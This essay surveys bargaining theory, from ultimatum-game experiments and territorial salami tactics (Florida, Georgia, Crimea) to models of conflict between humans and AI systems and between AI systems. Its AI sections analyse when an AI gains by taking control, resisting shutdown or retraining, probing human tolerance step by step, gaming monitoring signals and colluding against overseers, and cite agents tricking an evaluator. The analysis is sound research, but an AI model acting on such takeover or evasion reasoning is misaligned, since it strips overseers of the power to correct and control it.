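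Suppose two players divide 100 chips in an ultimatum game, and 60 per cent of responders insist on equal money while the rest accept anything. If the chips are worth the same to both players, the proposer gets 50 chips by offering half and an average of 40 by demanding everything. If the chips are worth three times as much to the proposer, an offer of equal money leaves it only 25 chips, so it does better to demand everything. But if the proposer can make a new offer after a refusal, it will take the refusal as a sign that the responder cares about fairness and offer more. Even responders who care only about money then have a reason to refuse and wait, so the proposer should offer nearly equal money almost at once.

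The students' behaviour roughly matched this prediction. Average opening offers, average payoffs and the lowest offers that responders would accept were all within 9 per cent of an equal split of the money. When chips were worth more to proposers, responders earned 52 per cent more than in the ultimatum game and proposers earned 28 per cent less. The published version, *An experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (2022), also finds that behaviour closely matched the theory.

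This supports the theory for contests in which refusing brings a better offer, but offers little evidence about those in which refusing starts a fight. The result may also depend on players agreeing about what is fair. In a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf, pairs of players had to divide the chance of winning a prize, and one player's prize was worth three times the other's. Some pairs settled on equal chances, others on a 75 per cent chance for the player with the smaller prize. Two states with rival historical claims may find it even harder to agree on what is fair.

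People were also less willing to give way when they played repeatedly with the same partner. Fanning and Kloosterman describe a 1999 study by Slembeck in which people played the ultimatum game twenty times, either with the same partner or with changing partners. Offers averaged close to half in both cases, but responders refused more often when they kept the same partner. A wish to look tough would explain this, as in the chain-store game.

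Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model of stubborn bargainers by planting stubborn players among the participants. Ordinary subjects imitated the stubborn players, as the model predicts. But the subjects made aggressive demands more often than predicted, and their standoffs lasted longer.

### How often states take land without asking

The political scientist Dan Altman has compiled the main data on territorial seizures. He counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*, and only thirteen publicly declared threats that led a state to cede territory. The count of threats excludes private ones, so the true ratio may be lower than nine to one. Still, the gap supports Maass's objection to models of demands and concessions.

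In about two-thirds of territorial faits accomplis, the state that lost the land tries to take it back at once. Most of those attempts succeed, so more than a third of these seizures fail fairly quickly.

Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 2024. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories. Small seizures meant to avoid war have largely replaced such conquests. According to the Dickey Center, however, Altman finds that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. Encroachers that don't know the defender's limit can be expected to make such mistakes.

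A small seizure may not be a step toward a larger one. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few of the attempts to seize territory since 1945. They trace many of these attempts to officers who hoped a seizure would help their careers. A defender trying to work out the encroacher's aims may therefore be looking for a national plan that doesn't exist.

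Leaders may also grab land to stay in power. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation whose cases include the 1982 Falklands dispute, finds statistical evidence that domestic turbulence leads to land grabs. It also argues that leaders who lack information and face a high risk of overthrow seize land in ways that are more likely to escalate.

### Florida, 1810 to 1819

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass derives five conditions that make gradual grabs attractive. Retaliating would hurt the defender, and the gain is hard to reverse. The encroacher loses little by taking it, can calm fears that it will want more, and expects further gains.

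Maass finds all five in the American annexation of Florida. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage an uprising in Spanish West Florida. Rebels took the fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced that the United States had annexed the area. The United States took Mobile in 1813. Meanwhile, another American agent had gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots and seized Amelia Island. Madison disowned the operation when Britain protested, but told Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots hand the land back.

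In 1818 General Andrew Jackson invaded Florida to fight the Seminoles and captured every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe rebuked him so convincingly that the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, believed Jackson had acted on his own. John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, then warned Onís that Spain would soon have no Florida left to give. Spain ceded the territory in 1819. In return, the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain and accepted a fixed boundary as far as the Pacific. Six years later, Adams was trying to push that boundary further into Texas, which by then belonged to Mexico.

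Spain misjudged who was behind some of the seizures, but it knew what the Americans wanted, since three presidents had been open about it. It gave way because its South American colonies were in revolt and the European powers had refused to help. Better information would probably not have allowed Spain to keep Florida. The case is therefore closer to Fearon's full-information game, in which a weakening defender gives up one slice after another, than to the models of hidden aims.

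### Georgia and Ukraine

Russia detached Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war in 2008. It had already given out Russian passports there and subsidised South Ossetia's separatist budget. After the war, its troops sometimes moved the border fences forward at night. Maass treats the United States as the rival that had to decide whether to retaliate. It flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did little else.

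In February 2014 Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. President Vladimir Putin first described them as local self-defence groups but later admitted that Russian servicemen had taken part. Ukraine's interim government told its forces not to resist. A speaker in the US Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* says Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

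Maass thinks Putin expected sanctions this time and went ahead anyway. In his model, an encroacher will accept sanctions if the gain is hard enough to reverse. Suppose a seizure is worth 10 now and another 5 in later gains, while the operation reduces the payoff by 1 and sanctions reduce it by 4. If the defender has a one in ten chance of undoing the seizure, the encroacher's expected payoff is 0.9 × 15 − 5 = 8.5. If the chance is seven in ten, the expected payoff is 0.3 × 15 − 5 = −0.5, so the encroacher stays out. Maass therefore advises defenders to make seizures difficult from the start, for example by stationing troops where they can resist, instead of threatening a war afterwards.

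How well the model fits depends on what Putin believed, and there is little evidence of that. Russia's prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at over $100 billion by the end of 2015. Maass infers that Putin had expected milder damage, because oil still sold for about $100 a barrel in August 2014. He also thinks the overthrow of Ukraine's president surprised Putin, which would make Crimea an improvised seizure rather than a step in a plan.

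Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 departed from its earlier salami tactics. The order of events fits Levine and Ohanian's hard attacker, the kind of sudden jump Gieczewski describes, and a preventive war against a Ukraine that Russia expected to grow stronger.

Crimea, the first slice, was still in dispute eleven years after Russia seized it. According to Al Majalla's *Are land grabs becoming the norm in today's world?*, US President Donald Trump reportedly agreed in August 2025 to back a plan for Ukraine to cede Crimea and the Donbas, then partly backed away from it. Anyone counting the seizures an encroacher keeps therefore has to choose a date for judging whether each one was kept.

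### The seizures that never happened

Maass chose his two cases because they closely fitted the model's assumptions, and the encroacher got the land in both. The cases show that the five conditions can accompany successful slicing, but not that slicing is rarer without them. Testing that would require cases in which a government wanted territory, found the conditions unfavourable and did not try to take it.

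Altman's data have a similar gap because they omit seizures that were deterred. Suppose a hundred governments consider a small seizure, and seventy drop the idea because the defender looks firm. Only the other thirty would enter the data, and their targets would mostly be defenders that looked weak. If twenty of the thirty kept the land, the success rate would be two-thirds, which would greatly overstate a government's chances against a firm defender.

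In the laboratory, researchers can observe the players who hold back. Tingley and Wang assigned the players' numbers themselves, so they know that those who chose not to challenge averaged about −1.8. But none of these experiments gave the defender an unknown cost of fighting in a relationship that continued after each concession and ended at the first refusal. They therefore can't show whether an encroacher in that position would repeat its first demand, as Tirole predicts, or keep raising it, as Gieczewski predicts.

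## Bargaining and control between humans and AI systems

A few writers have begun to apply the theory of war to artificial intelligence. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask whether humans and AI systems would fight. He considers AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy, and assumes that it has goals that conflict with human goals, reasons strategically, and has roughly human-level power.

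Even then, both sides would normally prefer some division of the resources to a war. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to fail to agree on a division.

### Why a deal could fail

Goldstein's first premise is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a conflict. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and they might fight over computer networks instead of land. Developers also can't tell in advance how a system will pursue a goal, especially in a setting unlike its training.

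Ignorance leads to war only when it makes the two sides disagree about the odds by enough to rule out a deal. Two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds. If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.25. If each gives itself a 60 per cent chance, each will accept 48 per cent of the resources. If each gives itself 70 per cent, each insists on 56 per cent, and the two demands add up to more than the total.

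Goldstein's second premise is that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also expects humans to be overconfident, since many may refuse to believe that an AI is something one bargains with. In models of private strength, by contrast, the players start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen, so a trusted inspector can help by showing both sides the facts. An inspector is less useful if the two sides would interpret the inspector's findings differently.

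The third premise is that power will shift quickly. AI systems improve as developers spend more on data and computing, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humans therefore have reason to doubt that an AI will keep to today's bargain once it is stronger. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources, and an AI now has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Under Powell's condition, no peaceful settlement can hold if that chance will exceed about 39 per cent in the next round.

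Growth of five percentage points a round would never meet that condition. But in Fearon's game without sudden jumps, the weakening side can avoid war and still lose everything. Slower growth in AI capabilities might therefore prevent a war without protecting the human share. Goldstein doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the models he relies on.

He adds that a war would be hard to limit once it began. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Familiar dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians, give human enemies some confidence that the other side will show restraint. AI systems may have no civilians or territory for humans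 to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

### An off-switch shifts power

Humans might try to settle the conflict by asking the AI to accept an off-switch. Goldstein points out that accepting one would weaken the AI and so change what each side can demand next. He compares this to bargaining over the Golan Heights.

In a hypothetical example of the difficulty, resources yield 1 per round, worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and war destroys a fifth of that value. An AI with an even chance of winning can expect 4 from a war. Humans offer it half of everything forever, worth 5, if it accepts a switch that would cut its chance of winning to 5 per cent. War would then be worth only 0.4 to the AI, and humans could reduce its share until that was worth only 0.4 too. Even if they gave it the entire yield of the first round, it could count on only 1 +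 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36. The AI refuses because this is less than the 4 it expects from war, although both sides would do better under the original offer than in a war.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise here or over an AI's right to improve itself, because even a limited concession shifts some power. That seems too pessimistic, since bargaining can handle limited shifts. A partial switch that lowered the AI's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent would reduce its war value from 4 to 3.6. Humans could compensate by giving it 0.76 of the current round's yield. If humans repeated the offer, they would be the encroacher, and the AI would gradually lose its power.

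The example concerns an AI that can already fight. Developers normally build in a way to shut a system down before it has any bargaining power, so the harder problem for them is whether the shutdown mechanism will keep working as the system grows stronger.

### When both sides want the same thing

An AI may have a reason to bypass an off-switch even if it shares the human's goals. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose its planned action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −5 to the human, who knows which. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is best in this case, worth 1.5 on average, because the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one.

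This depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an AI has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them.

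| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks first, users learn nothing about the code from a request. Users with version 1.0 refuse, because running the code would give them an average payoff of −1, and users with version 2.0 agree. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Users then know that any code they are asked about is new, so those with version 2.0 agree and the others refuse. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

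Garber and colleagues prove that the AI loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows. When the human knows less than that, giving the human better information can make the AI defer less. In a second example, the user at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI's best policy is to ask before running either kind of code. When the user can see the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the AI now runs one kind of code without asking. Letting the AI send a few more messages can also make it defer less, although it can always defer without loss if it can tell the human everything it has seen.

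These results assume that there is only one round, the human is rational, asking does not lower the payoff, and the payoffs capture everything the human cares about. If the human also values keeping control for its own sake, the policy worth 1.75 may not be the best one.

### When an AI gains by taking control

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI with its own goals. The AI receives a payoff of 1 in each round that it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p each round. Instead of cooperating, it can take control permanently, but it then misses the current round's payoff and takes a one-time loss of C. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) and taking control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C.

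If the AI's discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent a round, cooperating is worth 50.25 and control is worth 99 − C, where C is the payoff the AI loses by taking over. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75. If γ is 0.9 and the risk is 10 per cent, it takes over only if C is below about 3.7. If γ is 0.5, it wouldn't take over even if C were zero and the risk of shutdown were 50 per cent a round.

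Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable whenever the AI loses nothing by taking control and both sides know this, because humans would then want to shut it down first. However, he assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, even an AI that loses nothing by taking control would, in the first example, benefit from trying only if its chance of success were above about 51 per cent. If humans reduced the risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent a round, cooperating would be worth about 91 to the AI, and it would need a 92 per cent chance of success.

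Humans might be able to avoid conflict with the AI by promising to use the off switch less often. Saklakov's model doesn't allow such an offer, since it fixes the risk of shutdown and lets neither side make concessions. The AI would also have to believe the promise, and humans would give up some of the control the switch was meant to provide.

### When humans do not know what an AI wants

Powell, Wolitzky and Gieczewski weren't writing about AI, so applying their models to it is an inference. In the most natural reading of Powell's model, the AI is the encroacher and humans are the defender. The slices might be access to money, more computing power, or permission to act without approval, and a fight would be a shutdown or a struggle over one.

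Powell's central assumption, that waiting makes a fight more damaging, probably carries over to AI systems. In the simple model, the most a defender will give up equals the encroacher's chance of winning plus the damage a fight would do to the defender. If an AI has a 5 per cent chance of winning a struggle over its shutdown, and the struggle would do humans damage worth 5 per cent of what is at stake, they will give up at most 10 per cent. If hospitals and banks come to depend on the AI and the damage rises to 40 per cent, humans will give up to 45 per cent, although the AI's chance of winning is still 5 per cent. An AI with far-reaching aims would also have the usual reason to make them look modest until then.

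The assumption that the encroacher's aims are fixed applies less well to AI systems, because developers can retrain a system they distrust. Developers can also decide how much access to grant, whereas Powell's defender can only respond to demands. They can therefore start by granting a little access, as in Kreps's model, but only while they can still walk away. Nobody has a record of past AI behaviour comparable to the maps of territorial claims that Schultz and Goemans used, so it is hard to say how suspicious humans should be at the start.

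### When humans see an AI's gains only dimly

Humans may also be unable to tell how much an AI has already gained. In Wolitzky's model, a defender that sees only a noisy signal must sometimes fight over a false alarm, or the encroacher will take more. Similarly, an AI could keep gaining if its developer restricted it only with conclusive proof of misconduct. The model also implies that a tripwire works better if the AI can see the same signal as the humans.

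Developers can copy a system and test it repeatedly, which gives them one advantage over governments. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation of the noise. In Wolitzky's one-round game, reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the lowest possible risk of a fight from 62 to 30 per cent. But repeating a test doesn't help if it misses the same thing every time. Wolitzky also assumes that the encroacher can't tamper with the noise and that the defender knows what the encroacher wants. Both assumptions may be false for an AI.

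The choice of signal would matter just as much if AI companies bargained with one another. Suppose they agreed on a series of limits on their models' capabilities, and a company had to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Suppose also that they measured capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Each company would have to worry that a rival was gaining power unseen. In Wolitzky's model, the gap between the signal and the truth is due to chance. Here a company might be able to widen the gap on purpose, by improving its models in ways that perplexity doesn't capture. Lowering the limit would then only strengthen the temptation to do this, and the companies would need a broader set of measures. Such an agreement could address the danger in Powell's condition by breaking a large jump in power into smaller steps, but only if the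 steps that looked small really were.

### When an AI does not know what humans will tolerate

An AI that wanted more freedom might have to guess how much its developers or users would accept. Tirole's result suggests that if each person's tolerance were fixed, the AI would make one demand and then stop. But tolerance changes with the news, an election or a new manager, and the AI may not anticipate the change. Gieczewski's result then applies, and the AI keeps asking for slightly more until someone shuts it down.

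Both models assume that the fight ends the relationship. That may be true for the AI, but not for humans, who can replace it with a successor that may know what its predecessor did and where humans drew the line. An AI that serves millions of people could also make slightly different requests of different users to learn how their tolerance varies, whereas a state has only one neighbour to test on each border.

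The argument also assumes that the AI cares about later rounds. A system that cares only about finishing its current task has a discount factor near zero and gains nothing from a slow campaign. Humans can also be the encroachers. If they keep giving an AI more work or less freedom, they are in the position of Gieczewski's employer and may not know when the AI would start to resist.

### Slices without an opponent

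Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to take it. They reason that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI takes over these roles, voting and consumer choice may remain, but institutions will have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this position to oil states, which can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for tax revenue.

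Each step in handing control to AI would be attractive to whoever took it. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps humans in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Suppose each of 100 companies gains 2 by handing its decisions to AI, but each handover reduces the influence of every company's owners by an amount worth 0.05. A company gains 1.95 from its own handover, but if all 100 do it, each loses 3.

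This resembles salami tactics in that no single step is worth a fight. But here no encroacher is hiding its aim or watching for the defender's limit, so competing companies may pass that limit without noticing, whereas a clever encroacher would stop just short of it. Threats that would deter a rival state are therefore of little use, and the companies in the example need a rule that binds them all.

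People might not see the need to act in time. Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to grow quickly while humans lose influence over it, so the usual economic statistics would look good. They propose tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also warn that a remedy in one area can weaken human influence in another. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

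Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies argue, organise and resist, and he thinks that people's expectations of powerful AI may cause major conflict before the technology arrives. In game-theoretic terms, he is arguing that there is a limit to what the defender will tolerate. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The two sides disagree about whether people will resist while resistance is still easy enough to succeed, and neither offers a model that could settle the question.

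### Contracts as a commitment device

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that under current law humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can leave the other alone or attack it, and for humans attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI. The table shows the payoffs.

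| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can.

A right not to be shut down could give an AI reason to obey humans, but this depends heavily on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein calculate that an AI would obey if the right raised its payoff for obeying to 1,500 and left humans with 3,500. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000, which is impossible because the total would exceed 3,999. Humans would also give something up for as long as the right lasted, so an AI would have good reason to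 expect them to repeal it.

Contracts between humans and AI systems leave both sides better off. Humans might provide computing power in return for a new medicine. Salib and Goldstein accept that no court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, since nobody would be left to bring the suit. But a court could enforce billions of small exchanges, and a side that attacked would forfeit all the later ones. This argument is close to Schwarz and Sonin's point that a stream of payments can keep the peace when a single large payment can't.

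How well it works depends on how much trade is worth. Suppose trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff when neither attacks. Peace is then worth 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But each side would still rather attack if the other is going to, so it keeps the peace only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If trade adds 10,000, a one in nine chance that the other side will keep the peace is enough.

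For trade to deter an AI from seizing resources, humans must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they will, even if AI becomes better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on everything. Some trade would then be worthwhile, but it might not pay humans well, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that wages will collapse. Trade would also make the AI richer and perhaps stronger. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade avoid the danger of shifting power, but that holds only while future trade with humans is worth more to the AI than what it could seize.

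*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests broader rights, arguing that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AI to cooperate. It also points out that humans can take a system offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A power to shut a system down temporarily might therefore be easier to agree on than a power to delete it, because the AI would risk less by accepting.

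*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own the computing resources it needs and its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. That would transfer much of the power to switch the AI off from humans to the AI itself, so humans would face a commitment problem because they would have to rely on the AI to keep its side of the arrangement. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept the arrangement at first and abandon it later, and replies that such a system would have rational reasons to stay loyal.

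### What Goldstein would change

Goldstein also favours trade, and most of his other remedies follow from his premises. To reduce disagreement about who would win a war, he recommends better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI that reasons more like humans. To slow shifts in power, he would limit the growth of capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To make a war easier to limit, he suggests separating civilian from military AI and giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He would also consider letting them take part in democratic politics, since democracies rarely fight one another.

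Some of these proposals conflict. Goldstein suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they struggle to unite against humans. But these systems can't all think like humans, and a divided opponent is harder to make a deal with.

He says the analysis stops applying when one side is vastly stronger. Humans don't bargain with ants, because they lose almost nothing by destroying an anthill. In the formal model a deal still exists, but the weaker side gets very little from it. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, it would refuse any deal that left humans more than about 2 per cent. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument in the same way, although they expect most AI systems to have moderate power for some time. That period could be short if capabilities grow quickly.

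### Who the players are

Most of these models have one human player and one AI player. Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification by suggesting that the first very capable AI might have no serious rivals, and that millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. Goldstein thinks that separate systems could also learn to act together, perhaps starting with strikes and later sharing funds and protecting one another. He adds that they could wage something like a guerrilla war without having a government.

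But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a future in which AI agents serve different users and both cooperate and compete, much as people do. A deal with one system would then not bind the others. Saklakov suspects, but doesn't prove, that a single system with something to gain from taking control could be enough to start a wider conflict.

Another objection is that humans decide what an AI wants. If training worked perfectly, there would be nothing to bargain over. Salib and Goldstein argue that it often doesn't. In one of their examples, developers trained an AI to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The developers hadn't foreseen that the reward they chose would give the AI this goal.

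Training also makes this bargaining different from bargaining between states, because developers can use it to change their opponent's aims. An AI that knows this may regard retraining as no better than shutdown. It may also have trouble believing its developers' promises, because much of what it knows about them comes from data they selected.

Humans also have conflicting interests. Salib and Goldstein note that a company enjoys the benefits of replacing a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back. The same company may also be too slow to act. For example, keeping a risky system running might earn the company 10 and create a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 500 for society and 100 for the company. The company would keep the system running because its own expected loss is only 1, although society's is 5, even before counting how the risk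 grows with time. Saklakov adds that human factions may compete for control of an AI, and that one of them might offer it rewards for its loyalty. An AI in that position could gain power without taking it from anyone.

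## Bargaining between AI systems

Fearon argued that wars happen because one side cannot prove what it knows or cannot bind itself to keep a promise. AI systems that bargain with each other might avoid both problems. A system could show its rival the code that decides its actions, prove facts about that code, or commit itself to a program whose behaviour depends on the rival's program. No current AI system can do all this reliably, so the theory describes what future systems might do.

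### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Suppose two AI systems can each raid the other's computing power or leave it alone. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both raid, each gets 1. A system that raids a peaceful rival gets 5 and the rival gets 0. Each system does better by raiding, whatever the other does. Now suppose both submit a program that holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise raids. Both get 3. A system that submitted anything else would face a raid and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit programs that always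 raid.

The peaceful equilibrium breaks down if the two programs differ by even a comma. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run each other instead of comparing text. One such program, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, holds back unconditionally, say, 1 per cent of the time and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The 1 per cent stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, because eventually one simulation holds back unconditionally and every program above it in the chain copies that choice. A system that always raids gets only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 against this program.

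Other programs look for proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, which raids unless it can prove, within a length limit, that its opponent will hold back. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and hold back if the limit is high enough, even though each copy's choice depends on what it can prove about the other.

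Language models, the systems behind chatbots, could make the idea more practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them to approximately interpret each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which players can read each other's code, and some of the strategies were cooperative and others deceptive. A system may therefore misjudge its rival even when it can read the rival's code.

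Duclaux and colleagues also ran prisoner's dilemma experiments in which programs got only partial information about each other. More transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and it also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread at the expense of others. They see a danger in this, because some safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another, and systems that cooperate too well could collude against their overseers. Transparency that prevents fights between AI systems could therefore make them harder for humans to control. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which some AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others while trying to trick an evaluator. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, also raises the question of how much AI systems should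 be able to see of one another.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

In these examples, neither side has private information apart from its program. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds such information, called a player's type. Each player submits a commitment device that determines how it will act and whether it will reveal its type, and both decisions can depend on the other player's device. A player can hide its type but can't misstate it.

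They illustrate this with a country that can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. As in the earlier example, the defender's chance of winning a war is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. The weak point is in one of two places. A sneak attack on the right place raises the encroacher's payoff by 0.1 and lowers the defender's by 0.3, while an attack on the wrong place lowers the encroacher's by 0.2. The encroacher therefore won't attack without knowing where the weak point is.

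If the two sides shared the savings from peace equally, a strong defender that admitted inspectors would get 0.9 of the prize. It would then lose 0.3 to the sneak attack, leaving it with 0.6. It can expect 0.8 from war, so it keeps its secret and fights.

A commitment device lets the defender reveal all its private information only if the encroacher submits a device that will divide the prize according to strength and not exploit the weak point. A strong defender then gets 0.9 and a weak one gets 0.1. The encroacher gets 0.5 on average, more than the 0.4 it expects from war. If the encroacher submits any other device, it learns nothing and has to fight.

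DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support a wide range of outcomes, including efficient ones, in which nothing is wasted. Each type of each player must expect at least as much from the outcome as it could secure if the others punished it without revealing their private information. Because these devices check the facts, they don't have to give weak sides a reason to be honest, as a mediator who relies on the players' reports would.

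The theorem shows that peace is possible, but the same devices can support wasteful outcomes too. The players also have to settle on the same deal, and several may seem fair.

The devices in the proof recognise only one another, so they are as brittle as programs that compare text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a program that simulates its opponents and checks whether they disclose their types and keep to the deal. Like Oesterheld's program, it occasionally cooperates unconditionally, which a cheat can exploit. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. The design also hides from each program how deep it is in the chain of simulations, because a program that knew could behave well in simulations and cheat in the real game.

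### What code may not reveal

A system has to convince its rival that it will actually run the code it shares. This is hard with neural networks because their commitments may be implicit in a vast number of parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

Sharing code can also reveal the secrets that the conditions were supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each system could put a copy of itself into a sealed box. The copies would inspect each other and report only what their devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents.

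Some important facts, such as how well a system would do in a conflict, may not be in its code. The code also may not show how much computing power the system has already taken elsewhere, so a rival could still face the imperfect monitoring that Wolitzky studied. Hammond and colleagues discuss gaps in information, among other dangers, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*.

### Commitments made too early

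*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that there is no private information about the players and that every commitment is fully credible. AI systems can still fight in this model because they may make incompatible commitments before they can see each other's.

The model divides the interaction at a time T, when each system first knows which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and threats, then either divide the resource or, if bargaining fails, carry out their threats. Before T, each system decides how much to limit its future choices, for example by committing never to accept less than half. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop better ways to commit.

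Suppose a fight over a resource worth 1 would leave each system with 0.4. Before bargaining, each can stay flexible or commit to accepting no less than 0.55. Two flexible systems split the resource equally, and a flexible system facing a committed one accepts 0.45. If both have committed, they fight. A system therefore gains 0.05 by committing if its rival is flexible and loses 0.05 if its rival has committed. If each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other has committed, both commit, and the fight leaves each with 0.4.

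Given the rival's commitment, either system would have done better by staying flexible, so this outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's actual strategy. Each system chose sensibly given its beliefs, but both beliefs were wrong, and the systems had already committed by the time they could correct them. The post doesn't assume that AI systems will have accurate beliefs about each other before T or find some other way to coordinate, so it doesn't predict an equilibrium. Neither system in the example is stubborn by nature, unlike the bargainers who never concede in Abreu and Gul's model.

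A system may try to protect itself by refusing to look at its rival's commitments. A rival that knows its commitment can't influence the system has less reason to make one. But if both systems refuse to look, each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

More flexible commitments could help. Each program might demand 0.55 but agree to split the resource equally if the other program makes the same demand and contains the same clause. The post lists such conditional renegotiation among the abilities AI systems might develop. It would not help a system that had already made a rigid commitment.

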